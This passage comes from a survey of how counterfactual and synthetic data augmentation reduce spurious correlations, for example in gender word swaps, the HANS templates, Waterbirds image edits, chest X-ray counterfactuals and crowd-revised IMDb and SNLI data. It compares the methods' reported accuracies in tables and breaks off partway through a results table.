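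They trained word vectors on news text and on Wikipedia and measured how strongly these associated gender with art, mathematics, science, careers and family. The average effect size was 0.95 with name swapping and substitution, compared to 1.39 for the best variant that didn't swap names. Name swapping also reduced indirect bias, where two words with no gender of their own, such as "football" and "business", end up close together because both often occur near masculine words. It made clusters of such words 49% less pure by gender on average, whereas swapping only the short list of gendered words didn't solve the problem. Extending the list therefore helped with words that weren't on it, though much of the clustering remained.

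Some swaps are grammatical but change the meaning too much. The review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of "she gave birth" becoming "he gave birth". A dictionary doesn't record which statements are plausible for whom, so a programmer would have to add each exception by hand.

In languages with grammatical gender, swapping single words often produces errors. The Spanish for "the skilled engineer" is "el ingeniero experto" for a man and "la ingeniera experta" for a woman, so all three words have to change. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, wrote a program that parses the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must follow, and then generates their new forms. For the inference step, it scores every possible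 sequence of grammatical tags *m*:

Pr(*m* | *T*, *p*) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(*mᵢ*) ψ(*mᵢ*, *mⱼ* | *pᵢ*, *pⱼ*, ℓ).

The product runs over the grammatical links in the parse tree *T*. The factor ψ depends on the parts of speech *p* and the type of link ℓ, and is high when the two linked words agree. The factor φ favors leaving a word unchanged. Together, the two factors favor the smallest set of changes that restores agreement.

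The study compared its learned model with handwritten agreement rules. In Spanish, 97% of the rules' tag changes were correct, but the rules made only 51% of the changes needed. For the learned model, the figures were 93% and 74%. In phrases like "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), the model may still change the first noun and not the second because it doesn't detect that both describe the same person. Overall, it got about 10% of the tested word forms wrong in Spanish and 13% in Hebrew. Language models trained on the augmented text nevertheless showed 2.5 times less gender stereotyping on average across four languages.

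### Templates and sentence transformations

Templates give a programmer more control than word swaps because the program generates the whole sentence. Researchers have used them to train language models against sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), but the classic target is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the sentence pairs in the MultiNLI training set in which the second sentence used only words from the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these pairs and didn't in 261. About half of the 261 contained a negation that a model could treat as a separate cue. A model can therefore do well by predicting that the second sentence follows whenever the words overlap.

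McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test set to detect this. It has 30 templates with 1,000 examples each, and in half of the templates the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. One template generates "The lawyer by the actor ran", which doesn't imply "The actor ran". They chose a vocabulary in which every noun was a plausible subject for every verb, so a model couldn't succeed by rejecting odd sentences. BERT, a widely used language model at the time, scored 84% on MultiNLI but 0% on the HANS examples that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

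McCoy and colleagues then generated 30,000 new examples from the same templates and added them to the training set, which made it 8% larger. Most of the models now did very well on HANS, but they could have done so by memorizing the templates. To check, the researchers left some templates out of the training data and tested BERT on those. It did well on sentences that begin with an adverb such as "certainly" or "probably", but scored 0% on passive sentences whose conclusion does follow. The added data contained only passives whose conclusion doesn't follow, which introduced a new spurious correlation, and BERT had probably learned that a passive means "no".

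McCoy and colleagues also tested on an outside dataset of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), which used a different vocabulary and a construction absent from HANS. The added examples helped a lot on short sentences and modestly on long ones. They suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tried to get better transfer by altering real sentences from MultiNLI. Their most successful rule swaps a sentence's subject and object, then labels the pair "does not follow". For example, it pairs "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS as they added more of these pairs.

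| HANS examples | Second sentence follows? | None added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | no | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | no | 41% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | no | 33% | 77% | 83% |
| Passive | no | 1% | 29% | 13% |
| Passive | yes | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Second sentence is a continuous part of the first | no | 5% | 25% | 23% |

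The 405 pairs are about 0.1% of the training set and contain only one construction, yet accuracy also rose sharply on sentences with prepositional phrases and relative clauses. Adding examples with randomly shuffled words and random labels didn't help. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented subjects and objects but had seen too few examples in which the difference mattered for this task. This explanation doesn't extend to passives, where accuracy stayed low even when the number of pairs was tripled.

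But accuracy fell from 96% to 77% on examples where word overlap gives the right answer, so overall accuracy on HANS rose only from 57% to 62%. Another method from that period gave more weight to difficult examples already in the training set and reached 74%, although Min and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't direct, because they wanted to isolate the effect of the data.

Their rule produced some strange sentences, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage", and some wrong labels. For example, if the buyer met the seller, then the seller met the buyer, but the program labels this pair "does not follow". Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%, which suggests that 1,215 generated examples do little harm, but doesn't show what would happen if such pairs made up half of the training set.

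### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

The equivalent of a word swap for images is to paste an object onto a different background. The program uses a mask marking which pixels belong to the object, copies those pixels onto the new background and keeps the label. Sagawa and colleagues created the correlation in Waterbirds this way, and the same procedure can remove it if the backgrounds are random.

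Random backgrounds would also remove the habitat information that helps identify species in iWildCam, so *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* uses only backgrounds from cameras that have recorded the same species. This keeps the habitat roughly the same while varying details such as the number of trees. It can't help with a species that only one camera has recorded, because all the backgrounds for that species come from the same location.

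The paper uses a linear model to explain why such details are a problem. With a limited number of cameras, some details will correlate with a species by chance, and taking more pictures with the same cameras doesn't change this. The model has too little information when there are fewer cameras than ways in which backgrounds can differ. Suppose backgrounds differ in 1,000 ways, of which 50 concern the habitat. The 243 training cameras would be too few to learn the role of all 1,000, but randomizing the 950 that don't concern the habitat leaves only 50 to learn, for which 243 cameras could be enough.

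For tissue slides, the program recolors the stain. For bird calls, it pastes the call into another recording from the same region and simulates a different microphone setting. These rules raised the best score at new locations or hospitals from 33.3% to 36.5% for wildlife, from 75.3% to 90.5% for tissue slides, and from 31.8% to 37.8% for bird calls. The gain was largest for tissue slides, where the nuisance feature was a color that a program can easily adjust.

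A program that combines images also knows exactly where each pixel came from. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use this record during training. In the simplest case, they add the penalty

‖(1 − *M*) ⊙ ∇ₓ *f_y*(*x*)‖²,

where *f_y*(*x*) is the model's score for the correct label, ∇ₓ is its sensitivity to each pixel, and the mask *M* is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The product ⊙ keeps only the sensitivity outside the object, so the penalty grows when small changes to the background would change the score. For images made by an image generator, the exact record doesn't exist, and they estimate the mask by comparing the picture before and after editing.

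They also used Waterbirds to compare CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, with ALIA, which edits pictures with an image generator. Accuracy was 62.2% without augmentation, 63.4% with CutMix, 71.4% with ALIA and 80.7% with ALIA plus the penalty. CutMix's rectangle usually includes some of the old background along with the bird, so the comparison doesn't show that image generators are better than careful cutting and pasting. It also reports ordinary accuracy, not worst-group accuracy.

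### Rendering scenes from parameters

A renderer gives the programmer control over the whole picture. *PUG* (2023) uses the Unreal Engine, software made for video games, to produce images from a list of settings. Its animal dataset includes every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 surface textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. Each image takes about a second to render, and 64 graphics processors finished the set in about an hour.

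Because every animal appears in every setting, none of these factors predicts the animal. Experimenters can also create a spurious correlation of any strength by leaving out some combinations. If a model recognizes an elephant on a road but fails on the same elephant in a museum, the background must be the cause. Experimenters can rarely draw this conclusion from ordinary photographs, because the animal, its pose and the lighting change along with the background.

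Exact control over the background didn't make models robust to new backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on images of the animals on 50 of the backgrounds scored over 99% on those images but about 80% on the other 14 backgrounds. With only 30 backgrounds in training, accuracy on the remaining 34 was much lower. Varying a factor over a few values therefore doesn't necessarily teach a model to ignore it.

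Surprisingly, accuracy fell further when the experimenters showed some of the animals on all 64 backgrounds during training, possibly because the extra backgrounds then appeared only with those animals and became a misleading cue for the others. That would be the same mistake as with the passives in HANS. But this can't fully explain the drop, because showing at least ten animals in every texture improved accuracy on new combinations of animal and texture.

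PUG uses the Unreal Engine because earlier rendered datasets looked too artificial to be very informative about real photographs. More realistic rendering reduces this problem, but Nagano and colleagues note that models trained on simulated images often still need adapting to natural ones, and that building a simulator takes considerable human work. Someone has to buy or build a 3D model of each animal and each place. If all the elephants come from a single 3D model, even 3,072 elephant pictures show only one animal.

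## Images made or edited by generative models

An image generator can draw an elephant or a museum from a description in ordinary words, without anyone building a 3D model. But it gives the programmer less control than a renderer does. If the prompt asks for a waterbird in a forest, the picture may also contain a pond, or the bird may not look like a waterbird. The methods in this section therefore differ mainly in how they steer the generator and check its output.

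Most current methods use a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion. Its developers add random noise to captioned images and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. A negative prompt lists what the picture should not contain. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small set of images so that new pictures resemble them. A lighter technique, textual inversion, leaves the image network unchanged and learns only the numerical representation of a new word, which can then stand for a class of objects in a prompt. Inpainting repaints part of an existing picture. Given a mask *M* that is 1 in the region to repaint and 0 elsewhere, the program adds noise only inside that region:

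*zₜ* = (1 − *M*) ⊙ *z₀* + *M* ⊙ (√*ᾱₜ* *z₀* + √(1 − *ᾱₜ*) ε).

Here *z₀* is a compressed version of the original picture, ε is random noise, and *ᾱₜ* falls from about 1 to about 0 as the noise increases. The network then removes the noise and fills the region with content that fits both the prompt and the surroundings.

### Moving through a GAN's latent space

Before diffusion models became common, researchers used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) altered these codes to produce faces in which the label was no longer correlated with a protected attribute such as gender. The researchers added these faces to the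 CelebA dataset and trained classifiers on the enlarged set.

To edit an attribute, the program moves the latent code *z* in a straight line. In *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, Zhang, He and colleagues find the direction by fitting a linear classifier to the latent codes of, for example, smiling and unsmiling faces, and taking the vector *n* perpendicular to its boundary. The generator's image *G*(*z* + α*n*) shows the same face with more of a smile, and a larger α gives a larger change.

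If most smiling faces in the data are women, however, the linear classifier gives feminine faces a higher smile score. Moving along *n* then makes a face both happier and more feminine, so the generated data repeats the correlation it was supposed to break. Most methods avoid this by using labels for the spurious attribute. Zhang and colleagues instead fit the classifier twice, with different penalties on large weights, which gives two directions that mix smiling and gender in different proportions. Suppose one direction adds 1 unit of smile and 0.3 units of femininity, and the other adds 1 and 0.6. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the smile and leaves 0.3 units of femininity.

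They prove that suitable multiples of the two directions exist in a simplified setting with one binary spurious attribute. In practice, they try many combinations on a few images and keep one that leaves the smile unchanged, as judged by a person or by a reference model such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. The user doesn't have to name gender as the bias but does have to recognize a smile, which is a way of naming the core feature. The method also treats everything else in the combined direction as spurious, even if it is real evidence for the label.

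### Generators fine-tuned on each group

The simplest way to use a diffusion model is to describe each group in a prompt. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried this by asking Stable Diffusion for a waterbird on land. More than half of the pictures contained water, even when "water" was in the negative prompt. The generator had presumably learned the same correlation between waterbirds and water from its training data. The pictures also looked like polished photographs, whereas images in the Waterbirds dataset are visibly pasted together.

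Basu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the generator on the real images of each group and compared three methods. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small number of added weights. DreamBooth also teaches the generator a new word that stands for the images it has seen. DreamBooth works best with a few pictures of a single subject, but a group such as "blond men" contains many different people, so for the third method they divided each group into clusters of similar images and trained a separate DreamBooth model on each cluster. They used 3 clusters per group for Waterbirds and 20 for CelebA.

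The pipeline then has four steps:

1. Generate 5,000 images for each group.
2. Score each image with CLIP for how well it matches its class description and how close it is to the average real image in its group. Keep the top 75%.
3. Train a ResNet-50 on the generated images alone.
4. Refit only the last layer on the real training images, drawing equally from each class.

This design needs the most complete specification of any in this section, since Basu and colleagues assume that every training image is labeled with both its class and its bias attribute. The table below gives their worst-group accuracies. On UTKFace, a set of face images, the model has to recognize gender, and age is the spurious feature. In the "99.9%" columns, only one training image in a thousand breaks the correlation.

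| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 29.0% | 47.8% | 31.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 23.5% | 88.9% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 30.5% |
| Prompts only | 74.6% | 69.9% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 86.5% | 61.5% | 82.3% | 73.5% | 68.6% | 64.5% |
| DreamBooth | 89.3% | 82.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
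| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% | 84.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 60.5% |

On the original datasets, GroupDRO beats every generator without adding any images. When almost no minority examples are left, GroupDRO does worse than ERM on all three datasets, while the generators lose much less accuracy or gain some. There are then too few real minority images to fine-tune a generator on, so Basu and colleagues used generators trained on the majority groups and changed the prompt. For example, they prompted the generator trained on blond women to produce blond men.

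This transfer worked less well for UTKFace. Some of the pictures of "female children" showed boys, and others were grayscale or looked nothing like the dataset. CLIP failed to filter out some of the out-of-place pictures because they matched the description and there were too few real images of girls to compare them with.

The evidence for the CLIP filter is mixed even on the original Waterbirds data. Keeping the best 75% of the images gave 88.1%, compared with 84.9% for a random selection, which suggests that the filter helps. But keeping all of the images also gave 88.1%. Results were similar for totals between 5,000 and 20,000 images.

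How the classifier used the images mattered much more. When Basu and colleagues trained on real and generated images together, clustered DreamBooth's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.9% on Waterbirds and from 84.1% to 48.3% on CelebA, about the same as ERM. They attribute the drop to differences in appearance between real and generated images. Training on the generated images alone gave 87.4% on the real Waterbirds test set, so the last step with real images added less than a point. An earlier method also pretrains on balanced synthetic images but then fine-tunes the whole network on the biased real data, which can bring the bias back.

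### Keeping the scene and replacing the object

Diffusion Driven Balancing edits real photographs instead of generating whole pictures. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, in *DDB*, keep the background and replace the animal, so that a landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest. The program works as follows:

1. Train an ERM model and select the images in each class with the lowest loss. These mostly belong to the majority groups. In Waterbirds, 1,292 of the 1,300 selected landbirds were on land.
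2. Use textual inversion to learn a new word for each class from 20 to 40 example images.
3. Find the pixels that belong to the animal with LangSAM, a program that segments whatever object a text prompt names.
4. Inpaint those pixels with a prompt that contains the learned word for the other class.
5. Discard edits that seem to have failed.
6. Retrain the ERM model on the real and edited images, with adjustable extra weight on the edited ones.

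The edited images can cover shortcuts in the background that nobody has identified in advance, because the segmentation prompt names only the object, and everything outside the mask stays in the picture while the label changes. Spurious features inside the mask don't vary in any controlled way, because the generator determines what the new bird looks like. Yazdan Parast and colleagues still relied on group labels to tune the method for worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They took the example images for textual inversion from minority groups, using either validation group labels or training images with high loss.

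In step 5, the biased ERM model itself validates each edit. The probability it assigns to the old class must fall below the average it assigns to real training images of that class, and the repainted pixels must contribute enough to its score for the new class. If the generator has left the original bird almost unchanged, the probability barely changes and the program discards the image. In Waterbirds, the program discarded 531 of the 1,300 edited landbirds and 393 of the 1,112 edited waterbirds.

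This filter raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% on Waterbirds, from 81.7% to 85.8% on CelebA and from 80.6% to 81.2% on MetaShift. But it could also remove good edits. If the generator turns a waterbird into a convincing landbird but the ERM model still classifies the picture as a waterbird because of the lake, the filter rejects an especially useful picture.

The result also depends on the learned word. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.9% without textual inversion, and 90.5%, 89.9%, 93.0% and 90.3% with words learned from 10, 20, 30 and 40 example images. There is no obvious reason why 30 images should work so much better than 20 or 40, so part of the 93.0% may be luck in choosing the setting.

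The selection step assumes that each class has a clear majority group, but CelebA's non-blond class has about as many women as men. Of the 12,000 non-blond images that the program selected, 5,125 came from the group the method treats as the minority. Some images were also hard to edit because LangSAM had trouble finding the hair of people who were bald or wearing hats, and some of the dogs in MetaShift were tiny or missing from the picture.

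*Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier's mistakes to choose which parts of an image to keep. When an ERM model classifies a dog on a bed as a cat, the method computes a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to that prediction. It keeps those pixels, presumably the bed, and uses a generator to fill in the rest of the picture with a dog. The method needs no group labels on the training images and no prompt that names the bed, but it assumes that the heat map finds the spurious feature and that the ERM model makes enough mistakes on the training set to learn from.

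### Keeping the object and replacing the background

In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) keep the real bird and generate a new background, the opposite of Diffusion Driven Balancing. This makes the label less likely to become wrong. A detector finds a box around the bird, and another program traces its outline. FLUX, a newer image generator than Stable Diffusion, then inpaints everything outside the outline. Finally, they paste the original bird back in with softened edges and rerun the detector to check that it still finds the bird.

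One method makes four versions of each Waterbirds training image, with prompts for an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain landscape and a forest floor. Two of the prompts describe water and two describe land, so they already specify the bias. The MetaShift prompts likewise name beds, sofas, benches and bicycles, the objects that correlate with cats and dogs in its training set. The method also uses group labels for the training and validation images. These experiments therefore don't test whether generated backgrounds help when nobody knows that the background is the problem.

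Yadav and colleagues end up with 23,780 images, including the originals. From their counts and prompts, we calculate that waterbirds make up 29.6% of the images with water and 16.9% of those with land, compared with 85.2% and 1.6% in the original training set. The remaining difference comes from the real images, and the researchers remove it during the later training with class labels by drawing equally from the four groups.

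Their main addition is a contrastive step before that training. For each bird, the program picks two of the versions with different backgrounds and treats them as the same thing. The network turns each picture into a vector *z*, and the loss for picture *m*, whose partner is *p*, is

−log [exp(sim(*z_m*, *z_p*)/τ) / Σ_{*n*≠*m*} exp(sim(*z_m*, *z_n*)/τ)].

The similarity sim is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch, and τ is 0.2. Suppose a batch contains a gull and a sparrow, each once on a lake and once in a forest. If the network relies on the birds, the gull on the lake might have a similarity of 0.9 to the gull in the forest and 0.5 to each sparrow. The loss is then about 0.24. If the network relies on the backgrounds, the gull on the lake might have a similarity of 0.9 to the sparrow on the lake and 0.5 to the other two pictures,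 and the loss rises to about 2.24. Training therefore pushes the network towards features that stay the same when the background changes.

After this step, they train with class labels for two epochs, weighting the four groups equally, and then switch to GroupDRO. They use lower learning rates in the early layers so that the network keeps what it learned from the contrastive step. The table shows the results on Waterbirds with one part removed at a time.

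| Version | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5% | 95.4% |
| Without the contrastive step | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Without the two epochs of equal weighting | 87.7% | 93.3% |
| Without different learning rates per layer | 85.8% | 92.2% |
| ERM | 70.8% | 91.6% |

The contrastive step adds 2.9 points. The other two parts add 4.8 and 6.7, and neither involves generated images. Yadav and colleagues conclude that adding generated images isn't enough unless the model also learns to ignore the changing backgrounds. Their table supports this, since GroupDRO without new images reached 91.6%, two points more than their method without the contrastive step. But they don't report results for the same training recipe on real images alone, so it isn't clear how much the generated backgrounds contribute to the 92.5%.

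### Comparison with methods that add no generated images

The table below lists worst-group accuracies on the three benchmarks these papers share. AFR (automatic feature reweighting) gives more weight to images an ERM model gets wrong. Decompose-and-Compose cuts real images into the part an ERM model attends to and the rest, then recombines parts from different classes. This makes it closer to the pasting methods of the previous section.

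| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No new images* | | | | | |
| ERM (range across the papers) | no | no | 63.7–74.6% | 42.2–47.8% | 61.3–67.0% |
| Just Train Twice | no | yes | 86.4% | 81.5% | 66.2% |
| AFR | no | yes | 90.4% | 82.1% | – |
| GroupDRO | yes | yes | 90.6% | 86.3% | 66.0% |
| DFR | no | yes, also for retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
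| *Recombined real images* | | | | | |
| Decompose-and-Compose | no | yes | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| *Generated images* | | | | | |
| Heat-map inpainting | no | not reported | 77.9% | 69.6% | 75.3% |
| Heat-map inpainting with Just Train Twice | no | yes | 88.3% | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | yes | no | 88.1% | 84.1% | – |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | no | yes, also for example images | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
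| New backgrounds with contrastive step | yes | yes | 92.5% | – | 81.7% |

The figures for Just Train Twice and GroupDRO come from Li and colleagues, and those for AFR, DFR and Decompose-and-Compose come from Yazdan Parast and colleagues. The rows are not strictly comparable. Yadav and colleagues list Diffusion Driven Balancing at 88.4% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift, but its own paper reports 93.0% and 81.2%. They don't explain the difference, which is larger than most of the gaps between the best methods. They also count 39 fewer waterbirds on water than the standard training set contains, possibly because their detector missed some. The ERM baselines for Waterbirds also differ by 11 points.

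On Waterbirds, generated images have no clear advantage. Diffusion Driven Balancing scores 93.0% and DFR scores 92.9%, a difference within the sampling error of about one point, and DFR retrains only the last layer. On CelebA, DFR and GroupDRO both score higher than every method in the table that uses generated images.

In MetaShift, by contrast, all 611 cats in the training set appear with sofas or beds, and all 512 dogs appear with benches or bicycles, by Yadav and colleagues' counts. The test set shows both animals near shelves, a new setting. Just Train Twice and GroupDRO cannot give more weight to cats on benches because the training set has none, which probably explains why they barely improve on ERM. A generator can create such images, and the two best generative methods are 8 to 9 points ahead of DFR. Decompose-and-Compose achieves much of this gain by recombining real images, so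 new combinations seem to matter more than the ability to draw new objects. The test set has only 201 cats and 259 dogs, so the sampling error is nearly 3 points, and the difference between 81.2% and 81.7% is too small to be meaningful.

The cleanest comparison comes from a single paper, in which Li and colleagues ran Just Train Twice with and without their generated images. Adding the images raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points on Waterbirds, 1.0 on CelebA and 12.2 on MetaShift. These gains, together with the collapse of GroupDRO in Basu and colleagues' 99.9% setting, support using a generator mainly where some combinations are missing or almost missing from the real data.

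### Chest X-rays

In medical imaging, missing combinations are common and new data is expensive. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studies models that detect several diseases in the same chest X-ray. Because sick patients often have more than one condition, a model can treat any abnormality as a sign of all the others. A feature that is spurious for one label is therefore the core feature for another.

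Their editing program takes a real X-ray and a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass" and returns the same chest with the disease added. They built it without further training by putting the weights of RoentGen, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on X-rays from a Boston hospital, into an existing image-editing program. The user has to name each disease but doesn't need to know which diseases the model confuses.

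A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist each assessed 400 edited X-rays, and they judged 93% of the 800 to be realistic. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70%, so Cooke and colleagues dropped them from the remaining experiments.

They then added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and tested four published models on the edited images. All four models' predictions also changed for diseases other than the one added. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentiles.

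Finally, they trained a new model on a mixture of real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and edited copies, and compared it with a published model trained only on real NIH images. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. PadChest comes from a hospital in Spain, and neither model was trained on its images.

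| Disease | NIH, real images only | NIH, edited images added | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, edited images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs (effusion) | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
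| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains are large at the hospital that supplied the training images and, apart from hernia, much smaller in Spain. Some of the improvement may not come from the edited images, because the published model also differed from the new one in other ways, and RoentGen had learned from a second hospital's X-rays, which gave the new model indirect access to more data. The best of the published models trained on several hospitals' real images also did better in Spain on five of the six diseases.

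The edits introduced two new problems. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other diseases, although the prompt didn't ask for one. It also appeared in 92% of the edema images, but this is medically plausible because heart failure often causes edema. The second problem was that every edited X-ray had exactly one requested disease, so the new model learned that the presence of one disease made another less likely. The HANS experiment had the same kind of problem, because the added passive sentences all had the same label. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several diseases to some of the images.

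Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, tested a bias they had introduced themselves. Patients with a severe effusion are often too ill to stand, so hospitals tend to X-ray them lying down, from front to back. A model can use this view as a shortcut for the disease. Xing and colleagues created training sets with ten strengths of this correlation and built a generator that changes the view while trying to preserve the patient's anatomy. The generator needs labels for the view, the effusion, and the patient's age and sex.

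When the generator changed the view, a classifier changed its answer about effusion 11% of the time without the planted bias and 47% of the time with the bias at its strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so an ordinary test with the same bias would not have revealed the problem. In a second experiment, the rate of changed answers at the strongest setting was 59.3% for an untreated classifier and 11.5% for one trained with the changed views added. Neither repeating the underrepresented real images nor using standard augmentation, such as cropping and rotation, kept the rate near its unbiased level.

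This compares generated images directly with repetition, but the measure favors the generated ones because the training images and the test both come from the same kind of edit, as in Lu and colleagues' evaluation of naive word swaps. A low rate therefore doesn't guarantee better diagnoses on real X-rays with an unusual view. The edits may also alter the disease. When the base version of the generator changed the view, a separate classifier recovered the original effusion status in only 73% of the images, although some of the mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes.

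## Text rewritten by people and by language models

A mask can separate the bird from the background in a photograph, but text is rarely so easy to divide. The verdict in a film review may depend on an adjective, a star rating, a hint of sarcasm or all three, and no list of word swaps covers every case. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) therefore paid crowdworkers to edit the text.

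### Reviews and sentence pairs revised by people

The workers revised IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One reviewer described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. A worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8.

These instructions name the core feature but not the spurious ones. Someone reversing the sentiment of a review has no reason to change the film's genre, so a horror film whose review is edited ends up with one negative review and one positive one. In linear classifiers trained only on the original reviews, "horror" predicted a bad review and "romantic" a good one. In the combined data these words no longer predicted the label, although nobody had listed genre as a bias.

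The table shows the accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM), which here is a linear classifier based on word frequencies, and of BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test set | SVM, revised test set | BERT, original test set | BERT, revised test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
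| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than chance on the revised ones. BERT's accuracy fell much less, possibly because it was pretrained on a great deal of text in which the same patterns didn't hold. The last two rows compare training sets of equal size. Replacing half of the original reviews with edits lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on the original test set and raised it by 9.0 on the revised one.

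Results on other kinds of text are better evidence than results on the revised test set, which came from the same editing process as the training data. BERT trained on the mixture scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained on the same number of original film reviews. The scores were 82.9% and 79.3% on Twitter posts, and 89.4% and 85.3% on Yelp reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues did the same with SNLI. In one pair, the premise mentions an elderly woman in a crowd and the hypothesis is "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". An editor changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, so the hypothesis no longer followed. Because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes, a model can't predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

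That shortcut is strong in the original data. Guessing is right about a third of the time, but *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) cites 57.7% accuracy for a model that never sees the premise, and Kaushik and colleagues measured 69.0%. When they trained BERT on 8,300 pairs, using a mix of original and edited pairs instead of only original ones raised its accuracy on revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 77.8% to 73.5%.

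Three other workers voted on the label of each revised sentence pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Workers spent about five minutes on each review, and the project cost $10,778. The edited pairs amount to just over 1% of SNLI.

### Generating a new dataset and filtering it

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) had a language model write new sentence pairs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on SNLI or MultiNLI (MNLI) to produce a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis to match. The hypotheses often didn't fit their labels, so the researchers added a training penalty that grows when the generator gives a hypothesis high probability under a wrong label. They also discarded pairs with labels to which a second model, trained on the original dataset, assigned a low probability.

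The generator also reproduced the shortcuts in its training data. To remove them, Wu and colleagues built a filter around the *z*-statistic:

1. Choose features that should not predict the label. They chose single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis (absolute and relative to the premise), word overlap, and the predictions of a model that sees only the hypothesis.
2. Compute *z* for every feature and label in the data accepted so far, and list the highest-scoring features for each label.
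3. Take a new batch and discard every example that has a feature on the list for its own label.
4. Update the statistics and repeat.

If "sleeping" is on the list for contradiction, the filter rejects new contradictions that contain the word but can accept neutral pairs that do. The link between "sleeping" and the contradiction label therefore weakens as the dataset grows.

The filter rejected about 85% of the output from the generator trained on SNLI. Adding that output unfiltered would have strengthened the spurious correlations. Wu and colleagues then trained the generator further, rewarding it for imitating original examples that passed the filter and penalizing the words responsible when an example failed. They built one dataset by adding filtered new pairs to all the original ones, and a second by filtering the original pairs as well.

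The table gives BERT's accuracy. The "hard" test sets contain only examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. The training data was based on SNLI for the first two rows and on MNLI for the others.

| Test set | Original data | Original plus filtered new pairs | Original and new pairs both filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.5% | 90.7% | 88.1% |
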